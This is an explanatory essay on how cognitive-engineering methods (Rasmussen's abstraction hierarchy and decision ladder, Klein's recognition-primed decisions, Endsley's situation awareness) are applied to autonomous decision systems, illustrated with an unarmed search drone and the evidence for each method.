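# Human-like problem decomposition in autonomous decision systems: methods from cognitive engineering and the evidence for them

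## What does it mean for a machine to break a problem down as a person would?

Problem decomposition means dividing a decision into smaller parts, such as subgoals or stages, that a person or a program can work on separately. Human-like decomposition means trying to make a machine divide a decision roughly where skilled people do. Engineers have tried this in autonomous decision systems, which select or recommend actions without a person specifying each step. These systems include a rule-based program that plays an enemy pilot in a training simulator, a neural network that steers a drone, and a large language model that drafts a plan for a military staff. A large language model is a neural network that has learned from text and can answer, plan and act through written steps. Many of the methods come from cognitive engineering, which developed through work on the control rooms of power stations.

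Suppose an unmanned aircraft is searching a river valley for a pilot who ejected that morning. It carries cameras and a radio but no weapons. An hour into the search, its camera picks up a vehicle that the software cannot identify, driving towards a bridge that a friendly supply column will cross in twenty minutes. The aircraft can continue searching, turn aside for a closer look, follow the vehicle, or warn its operator, whose radio link is unreliable in the hills. A closer look would take about ten minutes away from the search, and the pilot may be hurt.

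### Dividing the aircraft's decision

One way is to divide the problem into stages: see, understand, predict, choose and act. The software detects the vehicle, works out what it is, estimates when it will reach the bridge, picks a response and flies it. The first three stages correspond to what the engineer Mica Endsley calls situation awareness. Builders like this arrangement because they can test each stage separately. Its weakness is that a mistake at one stage carries into the later ones. *Scaling Trusted Autonomy* (2026), which deals with robots in general, describes how one wrong identification can corrupt the task, the chosen skill and the updated picture of the world, so the parts may agree only because they share the mistake. If the aircraft takes a milk tanker for a fuel truck, for example, its prediction and its choice will be consistent with each other but both wrong.

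Another way starts from the aircraft's purposes, which are to find the pilot, protect people where it can, and get home. The next level down is functions, such as covering ground and keeping radio contact, and the level below that is equipment. (The engineer Jens Rasmussen's abstraction hierarchy is a five-level description of this sort.) Rasmussen and Lind (1981), in *Coping with complexity*, recommended that plant operators in trouble work down through such levels, first judging the consequences for production and safety, then checking whether other resources could counteract the problem, and only then looking for the faulty part. For the aircraft, this order makes identifying the vehicle less urgent than it looks. If a radio warning would protect the column whatever the vehicle is, the software can send the warning and keep searching.

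A practised operator who sees a lone truck on a farm road might recognise the type of situation and know what to do about it. The psychologist Gary Klein calls this a recognition-primed decision, in which the expert recognises the situation, thinks of one workable action and imagines carrying it out to check that it would work.

People mix these methods, and it is hard to say exactly how. Rasmussen and Lind (1982), in *A Model of Human Decision Making in Complex Systems*, worked from records of operators thinking aloud. They admitted that the records revealed little of the mental processing itself, but they found recurring "states of knowledge", points at which an operator had settled something and could move on. They arranged these states in a rational order and added the shortcuts that experts take, producing a chart now known as the decision ladder. They insisted that the chart mapped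 possible routes and did not model how people perform. So a machine that follows the chart is following an orderly reconstruction of what operators said, which may or may not match how they thought.

### Process, behaviour and priorities

"Human-like" can mean several things that are easily confused. A machine has a *process match* with a person when it goes through the same steps, a *behaviour match* when it makes the same choices and errors, and a *priority match* when it gives each consideration the same weight.

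Suppose that experienced operators who see the truck and the bridge usually turn aside for a closer look, and that they do so too readily at the end of a long shift. A neural network trained on recordings of their flights might turn aside exactly as often as they do, reproducing the effects of their fatigue. It could do this without any internal steps that correspond to "understand" or "predict", in which case it would match the operators' behaviour but not their process.

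A machine can follow the same process as a person and still behave differently. Another aircraft with the five stages but a poor camera could go through every step in the human order and mistake the shadow of the bridge for a second vehicle, which no operator would do.

A commander gives a third aircraft a ranking of priorities, with the lives of the pilot and the column first, then the mission, then the aircraft. The aircraft compares a million possible flight paths and chooses the best one by that ranking. It follows the commander's priorities, even though no person plans this way and the path may surprise everyone in the ground station.

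A machine can also have the wrong priorities while everything else about it looks right. If it ranks the bridge above the pilot, it will act just as its operators would unless the two compete. Agreement in routine cases is therefore weak evidence of shared priorities, however many routine cases there are. A printed explanation in human-looking steps is even weaker evidence, since the machine may have reached its choice another way.

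### From Risø to the simulated battlefield

Rasmussen joined the Danish nuclear research establishment at Risø in 1956 and headed its Electronics Department from 1962 to 1987, according to the National Academy of Engineering's memorial of him. The department supplied control equipment and came to study the people who used it. *Cognitive engineering research at Risø from 1962–1979* (Vicente, 2001) describes a prototype digital console in a research reactor, field studies of professionals troubleshooting electronics and working in a conventional power plant, and an analysis of more than 645 reports of human error in the nuclear and aviation industries. During the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, operators of the American nuclear plant could not tell what was happening inside it. *Understanding cognitive work* (Sanderson, 2017) traces one of the field's standard frameworks for analysing such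 work to a Risø report written in the aftermath of the accident, as a practical tool for engineers.

Erik Hollnagel and David Woods named the field of cognitive systems engineering in a 1983 paper, reprinted as Hollnagel and Woods (1999), *Cognitive systems engineering*. They treated people and machines as one system doing cognitive work. Operators have a mental model of the machine, they argued, and the machine has an image of the operator built into it. The designer's job is to make that image fit the real user. They considered a human being obviously a cognitive system, a human and machine together definitely one, and a machine by itself "potentially if not actually" one, in a passage that Flach (2017) reproduces in *Engineering ‘Cognitive Systems’*.

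None of this was a plan for artificial operators. Flach also quotes Rasmussen's 1986 book, which says that matching a computer to an operator's decision process "does not imply that computers should process information" as people do. Computers and people have different resources. The computer's results had to reach the operator at a step and in a form that matched the operator's decision process. Using the same descriptions to design a machine that decides alone needs its own justification.

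Some of the pressure for that step came from the military. Training simulations need enemies, neighbours and superior officers, and there are rarely enough people to play them all. In the 1990s the US Defense Modeling and Simulation Office asked for a review of how well programs could fill these roles. The resulting National Research Council book, *Modeling Human and Organizational Behavior* (1998), says that users judge a simulation by what they can see, such as whether troops move at a sensible speed along a sensible path. By that standard, a model needs only behaviour match. But the panel also held that realistic outcomes require models built on psychological theory, with attention, memory and planning represented inside them. It therefore treated process match as a means to behaviour match. This was reasonable, but the panel had little evidence that it worked, because most of the military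 models in use or in preparation had never gone through rigorous quantitative validation.

Unmanned vehicles have different requirements from training simulations. A simulated tank commander has to seem realistic to a trainee, whereas an unmanned aircraft that detects a truck has to assess it correctly, or at least act sensibly when it can't tell.

### Why build it this way at all?

Advocates of human-like design usually argue that people cope with situations nobody planned for, that operators can follow a machine that reasons in their terms, and that operators will trust it. These are empirical claims about building and using such machines, and each could turn out false.

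Much human skill consists of recognizing familiar cases, which complicates the argument from unfamiliar situations. In their 1981 paper, Rasmussen and Lind described how operators pick out a few convenient indications and treat them as signs of the state of the whole plant. This works well until a fault changes how the plant behaves, and then the signs mislead them. A machine that copied this method would be misled in the same way. In 1982, Rasmussen and Lind discussed a rarer ability that seems worth copying. Experts can notice that familiar symptoms have become unreliable and switch to a slow, careful search. This search compares the plant with its normal state rather than with a library of known faults, so it has some chance of finding a fault that nobody has listed. Tests on familiar cases can't show whether a machine has this ability.

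Early researchers thought that a machine that breaks a problem down as a person would is easier to understand, but that this benefit is easily lost. According to Rasmussen (1986), it depends on the designer correctly predicting which strategy the operator will choose. If the prediction is wrong, the operator may be worse off than with the old equipment, because she now has to work out what the computer is doing as well as what the plant is doing. Operators also differ from one another, and the same operator changes strategy as a problem develops, so "the way a person would do it" is not fixed.

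The claim about trust is the hardest of these to assess. Pfaff (2026), in *Fighting with Data*, a US Army War College monograph, points out that a soldier can check a classifier's "tank" label against the sensor data, but nobody can check in advance whether a course of action (the military term for a candidate plan) proposed by a language model will work. Trust then rests almost entirely on how closely the output agrees with human experience, and Pfaff warns that this can reinforce the biases people already have. For example, a machine that sounds like a good staff officer may win confidence even where good staff officers tend to be wrong. Studies would therefore need to show that people trust a human-like machine more when it is right and less when it is wrong, not just that they trust it more overall.

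### Kinds of uncertainty

All this would matter less if the aircraft could identify the vehicle. It can fail to do so in several ways, which call for different responses.

| Kind of uncertainty | In the search case | A response that fits |
|---|---|---|
| Missing | Trees hide most of the vehicle | Fly round for another view, or assume something and be ready to drop the assumption |
| Ambiguous | A clear picture fits both a farm truck and a rocket launcher under canvas | Look for a detail on which the two would differ |
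| Conflicting | The camera shows a truck, while a radio report puts an armoured car at the same spot | Work out which source has gone wrong |
| Deceptive | Enemy soldiers have painted a red cross on the roof | Ask who gains from the obvious reading, and check it by a route they don't control |
| Wholly new | The vehicle belongs to no class that the software knows | Stop forcing it into a class, act cautiously and call the operator |

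People seem to respond differently to different kinds of doubt. In *Coping with Uncertainty*, Lipshitz and Strauss (1997) analysed 102 self-reports of decisions under uncertainty, which they defined as a sense of doubt that blocks or delays action. When decision makers did not understand the situation, sometimes because the information had too many conflicting meanings, they mainly tried to reduce the uncertainty, for instance by finding out more. When information was incomplete, they mainly filled the gap with assumptions, which makes sense because the missing facts are often unavailable. The self-reports show only what people remember doing. Lipshitz and Strauss also found a kind of doubt that is absent from the table, in which the options are clear but equally attractive, and people weigh pros and cons. Even if a better camera lets the aircraft identify the truck with certainty, it may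 still have to choose between the pilot and the column, and it must then rely on its priorities.

Engineers have recently made similar distinctions for machines. *What Drives LLM Self-Reflection* (2026), on language models that forecast armed conflict, uses seven types of uncertainty and ties each to a fixed remedy. If evidence is thin, the model searches more widely, and if sources conflict, it compares them one by one. If conditions no longer match those it learned from, it resets the baseline, because more evidence would not help. *Scaling Trusted Autonomy* makes a related argument against giving a robot one overall confidence score. A score of 60% on the truck could result from the trees, the canvas or the mismatch between camera and radio, and the aircraft can't work out which way to turn from the number alone.

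Deception is a worse problem, because it may leave the score high. Defining uncertainty as doubt also misses deception, since an operator fooled by the red cross feels no doubt. *Better Decision Making Through Representation and Reduction of Uncertainty* (Brickner, Sheffer and colleagues, 2007) covers this case by defining uncertainty as the gap between reality and what the commander actually knows, whether or not the commander notices it. In safety engineering, *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025) distinguishes between gaps that more data can close, randomness that no data will remove, and "unknown unknowns". It puts malicious acts, such as jamming a small drone's radio link, in a separate category. This separation is useful in practice because a random camera fault might affect one aircraft in a thousand, but a painted cross that fools one aircraft will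 probably fool every aircraft running the same software.

Pointing out the uncertainty to people may not be enough either. Brickner and colleagues ran an experiment with sixteen experienced members of the Israel Defense Forces, who commanded a small force through six simulated missions with five decision points in each. Half had a map whose symbols also marked how uncertain the information was, and half had a map with standard symbols. The marks made no overall difference to the quality of decisions, although they had a significant effect at seven of the thirty decision points, where chance would produce one or two at the usual 5% threshold. With eight people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit. Participants could also ask for more information at each decision point. This took a little time but improved their decisions. Several still held back from asking,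 and the researchers could not fully explain why.

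## How do people break a problem down when they are unsure?

The classic account of how people divide problems comes from Allen Newell and Herbert Simon. In the late 1950s they helped write a program, the General Problem Solver, and they later compared its steps with what people said while working through logic puzzles aloud. The program used means-ends analysis, in which the solver compares its present state with the goal, picks out a difference, and looks for an action that would reduce it. If something prevents that action, the solver makes removing the obstacle a subgoal and applies the same method to it.

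An operator who wants to identify the truck in the valley might reason that the picture is too poor and that flying closer would improve it. A ridge blocks the direct approach, so the aircraft must first go around it, and before that the operator has to check the fuel.

Means-ends analysis works well when the solver knows what its actions will do. Cohen, Freeman and Thompson (1998) objected in *Critical Thinking Skills in Tactical Decision Making* that the problem-solving tradition neglects uncertainty and risk and has trouble accommodating recognition based on experience. Means-ends analysis also gives little help in choosing between subgoals when several would do.

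### Choosing subgoals to save thought

Correa, Ho and colleagues proposed in *Humans decompose tasks by trading off utility and computational cost* (2023) that people choose subgoals that make planning easy without making the plan much worse. In their example, someone leaves work to post a letter but rarely goes straight from work to the post office. She knows a café along the way, and the route from there is easy to work out. Going to the café first may make the walk longer, but she has less planning to do.

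To put this into mathematics, take a person at place s who heads for a subgoal z. Planning that leg produces a route of some length after some amount of search, so the value of the leg is

R(s, z) = expected value of [ −(steps in the route) − (time spent planning it) ]

A trip to a goal g is a chain of such legs. If Z is the set of available subgoals, the best chain has the value

V(s, g) = max { R(s, z) + V(z, g) }

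where the maximum runs over every z in Z and the goal itself, and V(g, g) = 0. People reuse the same landmarks on many trips, so the value of the whole set is an average over trips, weighted by how often each one comes up:

V(Z) = Σ p(s, g) × V(s, g)

The best way to break up the environment is the set Z with the highest V(Z).

Suppose a route takes eight moves, with three options at each. An exhaustive planner must check 3⁸ = 6,561 paths. With a known subgoal halfway, it can search four moves to the subgoal and then four moves onward, which makes 2 × 3⁴ = 162 paths, about a fortieth as many.

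That calculation assumes that the planner can reach the halfway point. Suppose instead that it finds a way there with probability p, and that if it fails it has to search the whole problem from the start. The expected number of paths is then

81 + 81p + 6,561(1 − p)

With p at 0.9 this comes to 810, so a one-in-ten chance of failure multiplies the work by five. At even odds it is 3,402, about half the full search. The subgoal still saves some search on average if its chance of success is above 1 in 80, but this counts only the failures that the planner discovers while planning. If the aircraft has to fly four moves to find out that cloud has closed a pass, it must also fly four moves back. Those moves take minutes, while the computer's search takes a fraction of a second. The formula subtracts steps and planning time at the same rate, which would be a poor fit for an aircraft with a fast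 computer, and the useful subgoals might differ from a person's.

Which subgoals are useful also depends on how the planner searches. In a simple grid task, Correa and colleagues found that a subgoal at the midpoint reduced the amount of search needed by two systematic methods but increased it for a random walk, because the walk often reaches the goal without passing through the subgoal. An operator's subgoals may therefore not suit a machine that searches differently.

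The researchers tested the theory on networks of places joined by links. They first compared several theories' predictions on all 11,117 connected networks of eight places. They then recruited people online and included the 806 who navigated efficiently enough. Each person learned one of 30 networks by making short trips through it. During a trip they saw only the links from their current place, but every few trips they saw the full map. The researchers then asked which places people would visit on the way, or set as subgoals, for ten trips.

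According to two rival theories (Solway et al., 2014; Tomov et al., 2020), people group places into regions, and the borders of those regions make natural subgoals. The table shows how much better than random guessing each theory predicted people's answers when the researchers asked them explicitly about subgoals. The scores are likelihood-ratio statistics, and higher is better.

| Theory | Predicted subgoal | Score |
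|---|---|---|
| Betweenness | The place that lies on the most shortest routes | 5,598 |
| Planning cost, searching one step deep, then two, then three | The place that saves the most planning | 5,183 |
| Planning cost, searching evenly outwards | The place that saves the most planning | 4,413 |
| Solway and colleagues | Borders of regions that give the shortest description of the best routes | 3,930 |
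| Tomov and colleagues | Borders between densely linked regions | 3,679 |
| Familiarity | The place that the person visited most often | 3,223 |
| Planning cost, wandering at random | The place that saves the most planning | 687 |

The planning-cost theory beat both rivals as long as it assumed a systematic search. A simple rule, choosing the place that lies on the largest number of shortest routes, did even better. The rule's predictions closely track those of the best planning-cost model across the 11,117 networks, so people may use it as a shortcut. It is unclear how they would apply it, since calculating it exactly means finding the shortest routes between every pair of places.

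This is evidence of what people choose, so it supports claims about behaviour match more strongly than claims about process match. People's stated subgoals were also only modestly related to the routes they had taken. Where several routes were equally short, people had taken one through their stated subgoal 75.4% of the time, against 70.5% expected by chance. Every link in the task also worked every time, so nobody had to plan a route through a place that might be closed.

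### Recognising instead of searching

Gary Klein had a research grant to study decisions, but the first fire chief he interviewed told him, "I don't make decisions." The chief insisted that he just followed protocol, according to ShadowBox Training's *A Primer on Recognition Primed Decision-Making (RPD)* (2025).

In the study that followed, *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground*, Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco (1988) interviewed 26 fire commanders, with an average of 23 years' experience, about 32 difficult incidents. The researchers identified 156 decision points, moments when the commander could have done something else. By the commanders' estimates, 132 of these decisions took less than a minute.

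From these interviews Klein and his colleagues built the recognition-primed decision (RPD) model. Klein (1997), in *Making Decisions in Natural Environments*, describes three variants of it:

- If the situation is familiar, the commander recognises what type it is. With that come expectations about what will happen next, the cues to watch, some realistic goals and a typical response, which the commander carries out.
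- If the situation is unclear, or something violates expectations, the commander tries to build a story that explains the evidence. Where several stories seem possible, the commander looks for the most consistent and plausible one.
- If the situation is clear but the response might not work, the commander imagines carrying it out and repairs any flaws. If that proves impossible, the commander moves on to the next most typical response.

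One officer led his crew into a burning house and aimed water at what looked like the seat of the fire. The water had less effect than it should have, and the house was becoming intensely hot and very quiet. He didn't know why, but he ordered everyone out, and the floor collapsed within a minute. The fire was actually in the basement. He credited a sixth sense, but Klein and colleagues thought he had noticed that the heat, the sound and the effect of the water did not fit together as they do in an ordinary house fire.

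In *Aviation Decision Making and Situation Awareness Study*, Roth, Klein and Ernst (2021) describe an expert helicopter commander who found a flaw in the standard procedure. He was flying soldiers to capture a man in a house. Three minutes away, he saw a wall around the house that was missing from the pre-flight pictures. The standard procedure was to land outside the wall, where there was plenty of room. But the soldiers had no ladders, and the man might be gone by the time they got past the wall.

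According to *Recognition-Primed Decision Model*, a page on Gary Klein's website, the model's central claim is that people's experience makes the first option they think of plausible. If so, they have little need to list several options.

### How often do experts decide this way?

In the 1988 study, commanders matched the situation to a familiar type at 127 of the 156 decision points (81%). They compared options at 18 (12%) and had to create a new response at the other 11.

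In 1997 Klein reported that 50% to 95% of decisions fit the model, a range he took from his 1989 summary of studies of tank platoon leaders, design engineers, firefighters and brigade planners. He also cited a study by Kaempf and colleagues of real air-defence incidents on Navy cruisers, in which officers compared options less than 5% of the time. These percentages do not all measure the same thing, because a decision made without comparing options is not necessarily a case of recognition, as the 11 constructed responses show.

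The variation within the original study is more informative. One of the fires, at an oil pumping station, took a week to contain and was unlike anything the local firefighters had dealt with. At the other fires, commanders relied on recognition at 117 of 134 decision points (87%). At the pumping station they relied on it at 10 of 22 (45%) and deliberated at another 8, nearly always in groups. (Klein and colleagues give the deliberated share as 59% in their text, but the counts in their table give 36%.) This is a single fire, and the commanders had more time and more people to consult. Still, they used recognition least often in the situation they knew least about, which is the kind that most worries designers of autonomous systems.

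All these figures for firefighters depend on commanders' memories. Most of the incidents were from the previous year or so, but four were more than five years old. A commander who compared options too quickly to notice would also have reported no comparison. Because commanders rarely saw alternatives, the interviewers often had to infer where the decision points were, sometimes by suggesting options that only a novice would consider. Colleagues read and criticised each coded account, but nobody measured whether independent coders would agree.

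The interviewers asked first about rules and deliberate comparison, and looked for other explanations only when they found neither. This was a useful precaution because it biased their questions against the result they got. It seems safe to conclude that experienced commanders rarely see themselves as choosing between options. But this does not establish how they choose, so a program that implements RPD may not reproduce their decision process. The study was also not designed to judge whether the decisions were correct, and the researchers noticed errors of judgement in some of them.

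### Building an explanation from poor data

Klein and other colleagues later developed the data/frame theory of sensemaking, a fuller account of what people do when a situation is unclear. Sun and Wang (2013) summarise it in *The Parietal Cortex in Sensemaking*. A frame is an explanatory structure, such as a story or a diagnosis. People fit the data to a frame and adjust the frame to the data until the two agree.

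The frame also affects what people treat as data. An operator who thinks the truck is a farm vehicle may look for a barn at the end of the road, while one who suspects it is a rocket launcher may study the shape of the canvas. In Sun and Wang's example, an analyst has a map of past attacks by several armed groups and must judge which group carried out a new one. The new attack's distance from each group's usual area matters only if the analyst thinks of the groups as having areas.

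This is persuasive as a description, but it gives a programmer no rule for when to give up a frame. People can also settle on the wrong frame. Zachary, Rosoff and colleagues argue in *Context as a Cognitive Process* that theories of recognition and situation awareness have worked best on bounded problems such as putting out fires and flying aircraft. On their own, these theories give a decision maker no easy way to find a different explanation for the same events, which increases the risk of being deceived.

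### Checking the first answer

Naval officers face this risk when an unidentified aircraft approaches. In 1987 the crew of the USS Stark failed to stop an attack by an Iraqi aircraft, and in 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner that they had mistaken for an attacker. Cohen, Freeman and Wolf (1996) had such cases in mind when they proposed the Recognition/Metacognition model in *Metarecognition in Time-Stressed Decision Making*. In this model, experts start from what they recognise and then check it.

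People who are unsure look for gaps in the evidence, conflicts, and conclusions that rest on shaky assumptions. They can correct a problem by collecting more data, searching their memory for something relevant, or changing an assumption and seeing what follows. Checking takes time, so they first apply a "quick test" and think further only if the delay is acceptable, a mistake would be serious, and something about the situation is unfamiliar or doesn't fit.

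Cohen, Freeman and Thompson give an example from the Gulf of Sidra, off Libya. An aircraft appeared at close range, headed for an American ship and ignored radio warnings, then began to circle. The tactical action officer suspected an attack, but an attacker had no reason to stop and circle. The best explanation he could find was that its radar had broken. The captain tried a different story, that this was a friendly aircraft with a broken radio, flying the triangle that returning aircraft used to identify themselves. The triangle was badly flown, so he also had to explain something away, but less than the officer did. He correctly judged the aircraft friendly, but kept weapons ready in case he was wrong.

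*Thinking Naturally about Uncertainty* (Cohen and Freeman, 1996) contrasts the model with Bayesian methods, which update the probability of each hypothesis as evidence arrives. It criticises these methods for reducing conflicting evidence to a statistical average, whereas real decision makers treat the conflict as a problem to solve. In the earlier example, a camera shows a truck and a radio report places an armoured car at the same spot. If the two possibilities start out equally likely and each source is right 90% of the time, the reports cancel out and the probability of each stays at 50%. But two independent sources that accurate would disagree only 18% of the time, so the disagreement is a reason to suspect another explanation, perhaps that there are two vehicles.

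If a Bayesian model includes the possibility of two vehicles, or of an outdated radio report, the clash will make those possibilities more likely. The complaint is therefore strongest against models with a fixed list of hypotheses, since updating can't raise the probability of a hypothesis that isn't on the list. Cohen and his colleagues were right that people often extend the list as they go, and a machine would need some way to do the same, whatever method it then used to weigh the hypotheses.

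The evidence for the model comes from interviews about nine naval incidents and from training experiments. In one experiment, 40 officers had 90 minutes of training in this kind of checking, and a control group of 20 had other lessons. At each pause in a simulated scenario, the trained officers found an average of 1.4 pieces of conflicting evidence, compared with 0.9 for the control group. In one of the two test scenarios, 77% of the trained officers agreed with an expert's assessment, compared with 43% of the control group, but the training made no difference in the other. In a second experiment, with 35 officers, longer training and no control group, agreement again improved in only one of two scenarios. The expert had designed the scenarios, so agreement with him is an imperfect measure of accuracy.

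Cohen, Freeman and colleagues found in a separate test, reported in *Training Critical Thinking Skills for Battlefield Situation Assessment*, that similar training did not reduce officers' confidence in their evaluations. This bears on the worry that officers who learn to question everything will hesitate. The experiments are fair evidence that people can learn this kind of checking and that it sometimes helps. The evidence on whether experts do it without being taught comes mostly from the interviews.

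Lipshitz and Strauss, who studied self-reports on a wider range of decisions, wanted an alternative to the textbook advice on uncertainty. The textbooks recommend gathering information, estimating probabilities for whatever remains in doubt, and putting them into a formula. They objected that information is often unavailable or misleading, and that in many practical matters nobody knows how to calculate a probability. They found two strategies in the reports besides reducing doubt, making assumptions, and weighing pros and cons. One is forestalling, which means preparing for a bad outcome, as when the aircraft's operator asks the column to be ready to stop in case the truck is hostile. The other is suppression, which means ignoring the doubt and carrying on.

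A machine that copied all five would match human behaviour more closely than one that left out suppression, but few designers would want a machine to ignore doubts merely because people do. Acting despite doubt can be sensible when there is no time to think, and the quick test gives a reason for doing so. Suppression is a problem because a person may do it without such a reason.

### When recognition misleads experts

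Daniel Kahneman, known for his research on errors of intuition, and Klein, known for studying its successes, compared their views in a 2009 paper subtitled "A failure to disagree". They agreed that intuition should be trusted only when the environment contains reliable cues and the expert has had enough practice, with feedback, to learn them. Firefighting comes fairly close to meeting these conditions, because burning buildings follow physical regularities and a commander usually finds out soon whether the water is working. Long-range political forecasting does not meet them, however experienced the forecaster is.

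Bad feedback can also teach people the wrong lesson. Kahneman and Klein retold the story of an early twentieth-century physician known for sensing which patients were about to develop typhoid. He felt their tongues without washing his hands between patients, so he was spreading the disease he predicted. Each correct prediction would have made him more confident, and Kahneman and Klein warned that confidence is a poor guide to whether an intuition is right.

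Military decisions fall in between. Officers can learn how aircraft move and what radar can detect, because both are stable. An opponent's intentions are harder to learn, because real attacks are rare and an officer may never find out whether a contact that turned away was hostile. The opponent also has some control over the cues. The quick test offers limited protection against this, because it prompts more thought only when something looks unusual, and an attacker who knows what routine traffic looks like can imitate it.

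## How do cognitive engineers turn expert work into a design for a machine?

Cognitive engineers must analyze an interview with an expert, such as a fire commander, before a programmer can build from it. They can use Rasmussen's abstraction hierarchy to describe the work itself, his decision ladder to follow a decision from the first signal to the action, and Endsley's goal-directed task analysis to record what experts want to know.

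### Mapping the work

The abstraction hierarchy describes a workplace at five levels. Rasmussen and Goodstein (1987), in *Decision Support in Supervisory Control of High-Risk Industrial Systems*, explain the levels for an industrial plant. At the bottom is the layout of the equipment, and above that is what each piece can do, such as the pressure and flow a pump delivers. Then come general functions such as cooling, balances of energy and mass, and finally the plant's purposes, including the limits on dangerous releases. For the search aircraft, the levels might look like this:

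| Level | What it describes | In the search case |
|---|---|---|
| Functional purpose | Why the system exists | Find the pilot, protect people, get home |
| Abstract function | Quantities and values to keep in balance | Fuel, search time, risk to the pilot and the column |
| Generalised function | What has to happen, whatever the equipment | Covering ground, identifying vehicles, keeping contact |
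| Physical function | What the equipment can do | Camera resolution, radio range, top speed |
| Physical form | Where things are and what they look like | The camera's mounting, the ridge, the bridge |

Links between neighbouring levels connect means to ends. For any item, the level above gives the reason it matters, and the level below gives the ways to achieve it. An end can have several means, and one means can serve several ends, as the camera does when it both covers ground and identifies vehicles.

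A separate axis runs from wholes to parts, for example from the aircraft to its sensors to the camera lens. It is easy to confuse with Rasmussen's hierarchy, which links means to ends, such as a camera to searching. The defence contractor ManTech's *Review of AWW C2 Related Reports for Insights to ACWA* (2004) describes a frigate study that split missions into their component tasks over five levels, and warns readers not to mistake this for Rasmussen's hierarchy.

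If the aircraft's radio fails, its software can follow the links upwards to find that contact with the operator, and therefore the safety of the column, is now at risk. It can then follow the links back down to find another means, such as climbing above the ridge.

The upper levels also hold the reasons for a design, which engineers often fail to write down. Rasmussen and Goodstein considered this a serious gap. An operator who is thinking of overriding a safety device needs to know why it is there, and the person who knew has often moved to another job. A machine can also need to know the reason for a rule. Suppose the aircraft has a rule to stay above 300 metres near the river. If the rule is there because of power cables, the aircraft can safely fly lower where there are none, but not if the rule is there because friendly artillery is firing across the valley.

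### Climbing the decision ladder

The decision ladder alternates between activities and the states of knowledge they produce. *A Comparison of the Decision Ladder Template and the Recognition-Primed Decision Model* (Naikar, 2010) describes the ladder as having a left leg for analysing the situation, a top for weighing options and choosing a goal, and a right leg for planning and acting.

| Activity | Resulting state of knowledge | In the search case |
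|---|---|---|
| Activation | Alert | Something is moving on the road |
| Observe | Information | A vehicle, with its size, speed and heading |
| Identify | System state | An unknown vehicle is approaching the bridge |
| Predict consequences | Options | Keep searching, look closer, follow or warn |
| Evaluate | Chosen goal | Protect the column and resume the search soon |
| Predict consequences of the goal | Target state | The operator has a warning and the aircraft is back on its search path |
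| Choose tasks and resources | Tasks and resources | Regain radio contact and send a picture |
| Plan procedure | Procedure | Climb, transmit, turn back |
| Execute | | The aircraft flies the plan |

Novices tend to go through the whole sequence, as do experts facing something unfamiliar. Rasmussen called this slow reasoning *knowledge-based* behaviour.

On familiar tasks, experts take shortcuts. A *shunt* goes from an activity to a state of knowledge further along the ladder. An operator who is still observing might see a distress flare and know at once which procedure to follow. A *leap* connects two states of knowledge directly. Once the operator knows a vehicle is an ambulance, she knows her task is to leave it alone. Enemy soldiers exploit this leap by painting a red cross on a truck. Both shortcuts are *rule-based* behaviour. *Skill-based* behaviour goes straight from activation to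 execution, as when a gust tips the aircraft and the autopilot levels the wings.

Rasmussen set out this scheme in *Skills, Rules, and Knowledge* in 1983, and Mary Cummings later used it to allocate tasks between people and machines. The levels can operate at the same time. For example, the autopilot keeps the wings level while other software reasons about the truck.

Shortcuts save effort but expose people to particular kinds of error, a point that *Revisualizing the Decision Ladder in Terms of Flow* (2026) credits to the psychologist James Reason. Rasmussen and Goodstein therefore saw merit in displays that push experienced operators to reason more slowly, because no stock of quick responses covers every situation. In *Ecological Interface Design*, Vicente and Rasmussen later advised designers not to force people to think at a higher level than the task demands. The two recommendations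 are compatible if someone can tell which situations are familiar. The decision ladder has no test for this, so the aircraft's programmers would have to invent one.

They would also have to decide how the software carries out each activity. Naikar could fit all three variants of Klein's recognition-primed decision model on the ladder, but not the methods they involve, such as matching features, building a story or imagining a plan in action. The framework deliberately leaves these methods to a later stage of analysis, because several may do the same job. For "identify", the software could use a neural network, a table of vehicle silhouettes or a call to the operator.

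### Asking what experts need to know

Goal-directed task analysis begins with interviews. The analyst asks experienced people what they are trying to achieve, what decisions each goal involves and what they would ideally want to know when making them, whatever their current equipment shows. The analyst then sorts these information needs by Endsley's three levels of situation awareness and asks other experts to correct the result. One branch for the search aircraft might be:

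- Goal: protect the column without abandoning the pilot
  - Decision: does the vehicle threaten the column?
    - Perceive: the vehicle's position, speed and visible load, and the column's position
    - Understand: whether its appearance and route fit local traffic
    - Predict: when it and the column will reach the bridge, and how much fuel a detour would leave

This gives the programmer specific things to calculate. If the vehicle is 12 kilometres from the bridge and travelling at 40 kilometres an hour, it will arrive in 18 minutes, two minutes before the column.

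The *Cognitive Engineering Toolkit* (2020), from the American research organisation MITRE, outlines a similar process for projects lasting six months to a year. A team interviews experts, lists the experts' decisions in a table of requirements, develops storyboards with users and evaluates mock-ups.

The method depends on experts knowing what information they use, but the officer who ordered his crew out of the burning house could not have listed the cues that alarmed him. Experts may also ask for more information than they need, and a list of everything they would like to know includes no rule for deciding when the aircraft has enough.

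### The missing numbers

None of these methods settles whether the aircraft should take the closer look. Suppose that the operator will stop the column only if the aircraft confirms that the truck is hostile, and that a closer look always gives the right answer. Let *p* be the probability that the truck is hostile, *h* the average number of lives that stopping the column would save if it is, and *c* the average number lost by leaving the pilot for ten minutes. The look is worth taking if

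p × h > c

If *h* is 0.5 and *c* is 0.02, the aircraft should look whenever *p* is above 4%. If the commander gives the pilot's life twice the weight of each life in the column, the threshold rises to 8%. The hierarchy has a level for such values and the ladder has an activity called "evaluate", but someone still has to supply the weighting and the probability. The same comparison determines when to stop looking. A second look takes another ten minutes, and by then the column will have reached the bridge.

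Rasmussen and Goodstein deliberately left the ranking of goals to operators, who know the current policies and resources. That works in a control room, but operators can't send a ranking to an aircraft that has lost its radio link.

### A decision aid for Canadian frigates

Stéphane Paradis and his colleagues at Defence R&D Canada, the country's military research agency, used cognitive engineering to design a decision aid for Canada's Halifax-class frigates. Officers on these warships have to judge which approaching aircraft and missiles are dangerous, and an earlier study had found limitations in the existing command system. The agency's *Advanced Threat Assessment Capability (ATAC)* (2003) reproduces the network of goals behind the design. Judging how threatening an object is requires inferring its intent, capabilities and identity. Those inferences depend on tracking the object, which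 depends on particular radars and other sensors.

The prototype's display followed this breakdown, showing an object's capability and intent on separate scales and giving the object a threat score. In the example on the fact sheet, a missile from a shore battery scored 8.5, and a graph showed the score changing when the missile was launched and when it descended to skim the sea. An officer could change the score or restore the calculated value.

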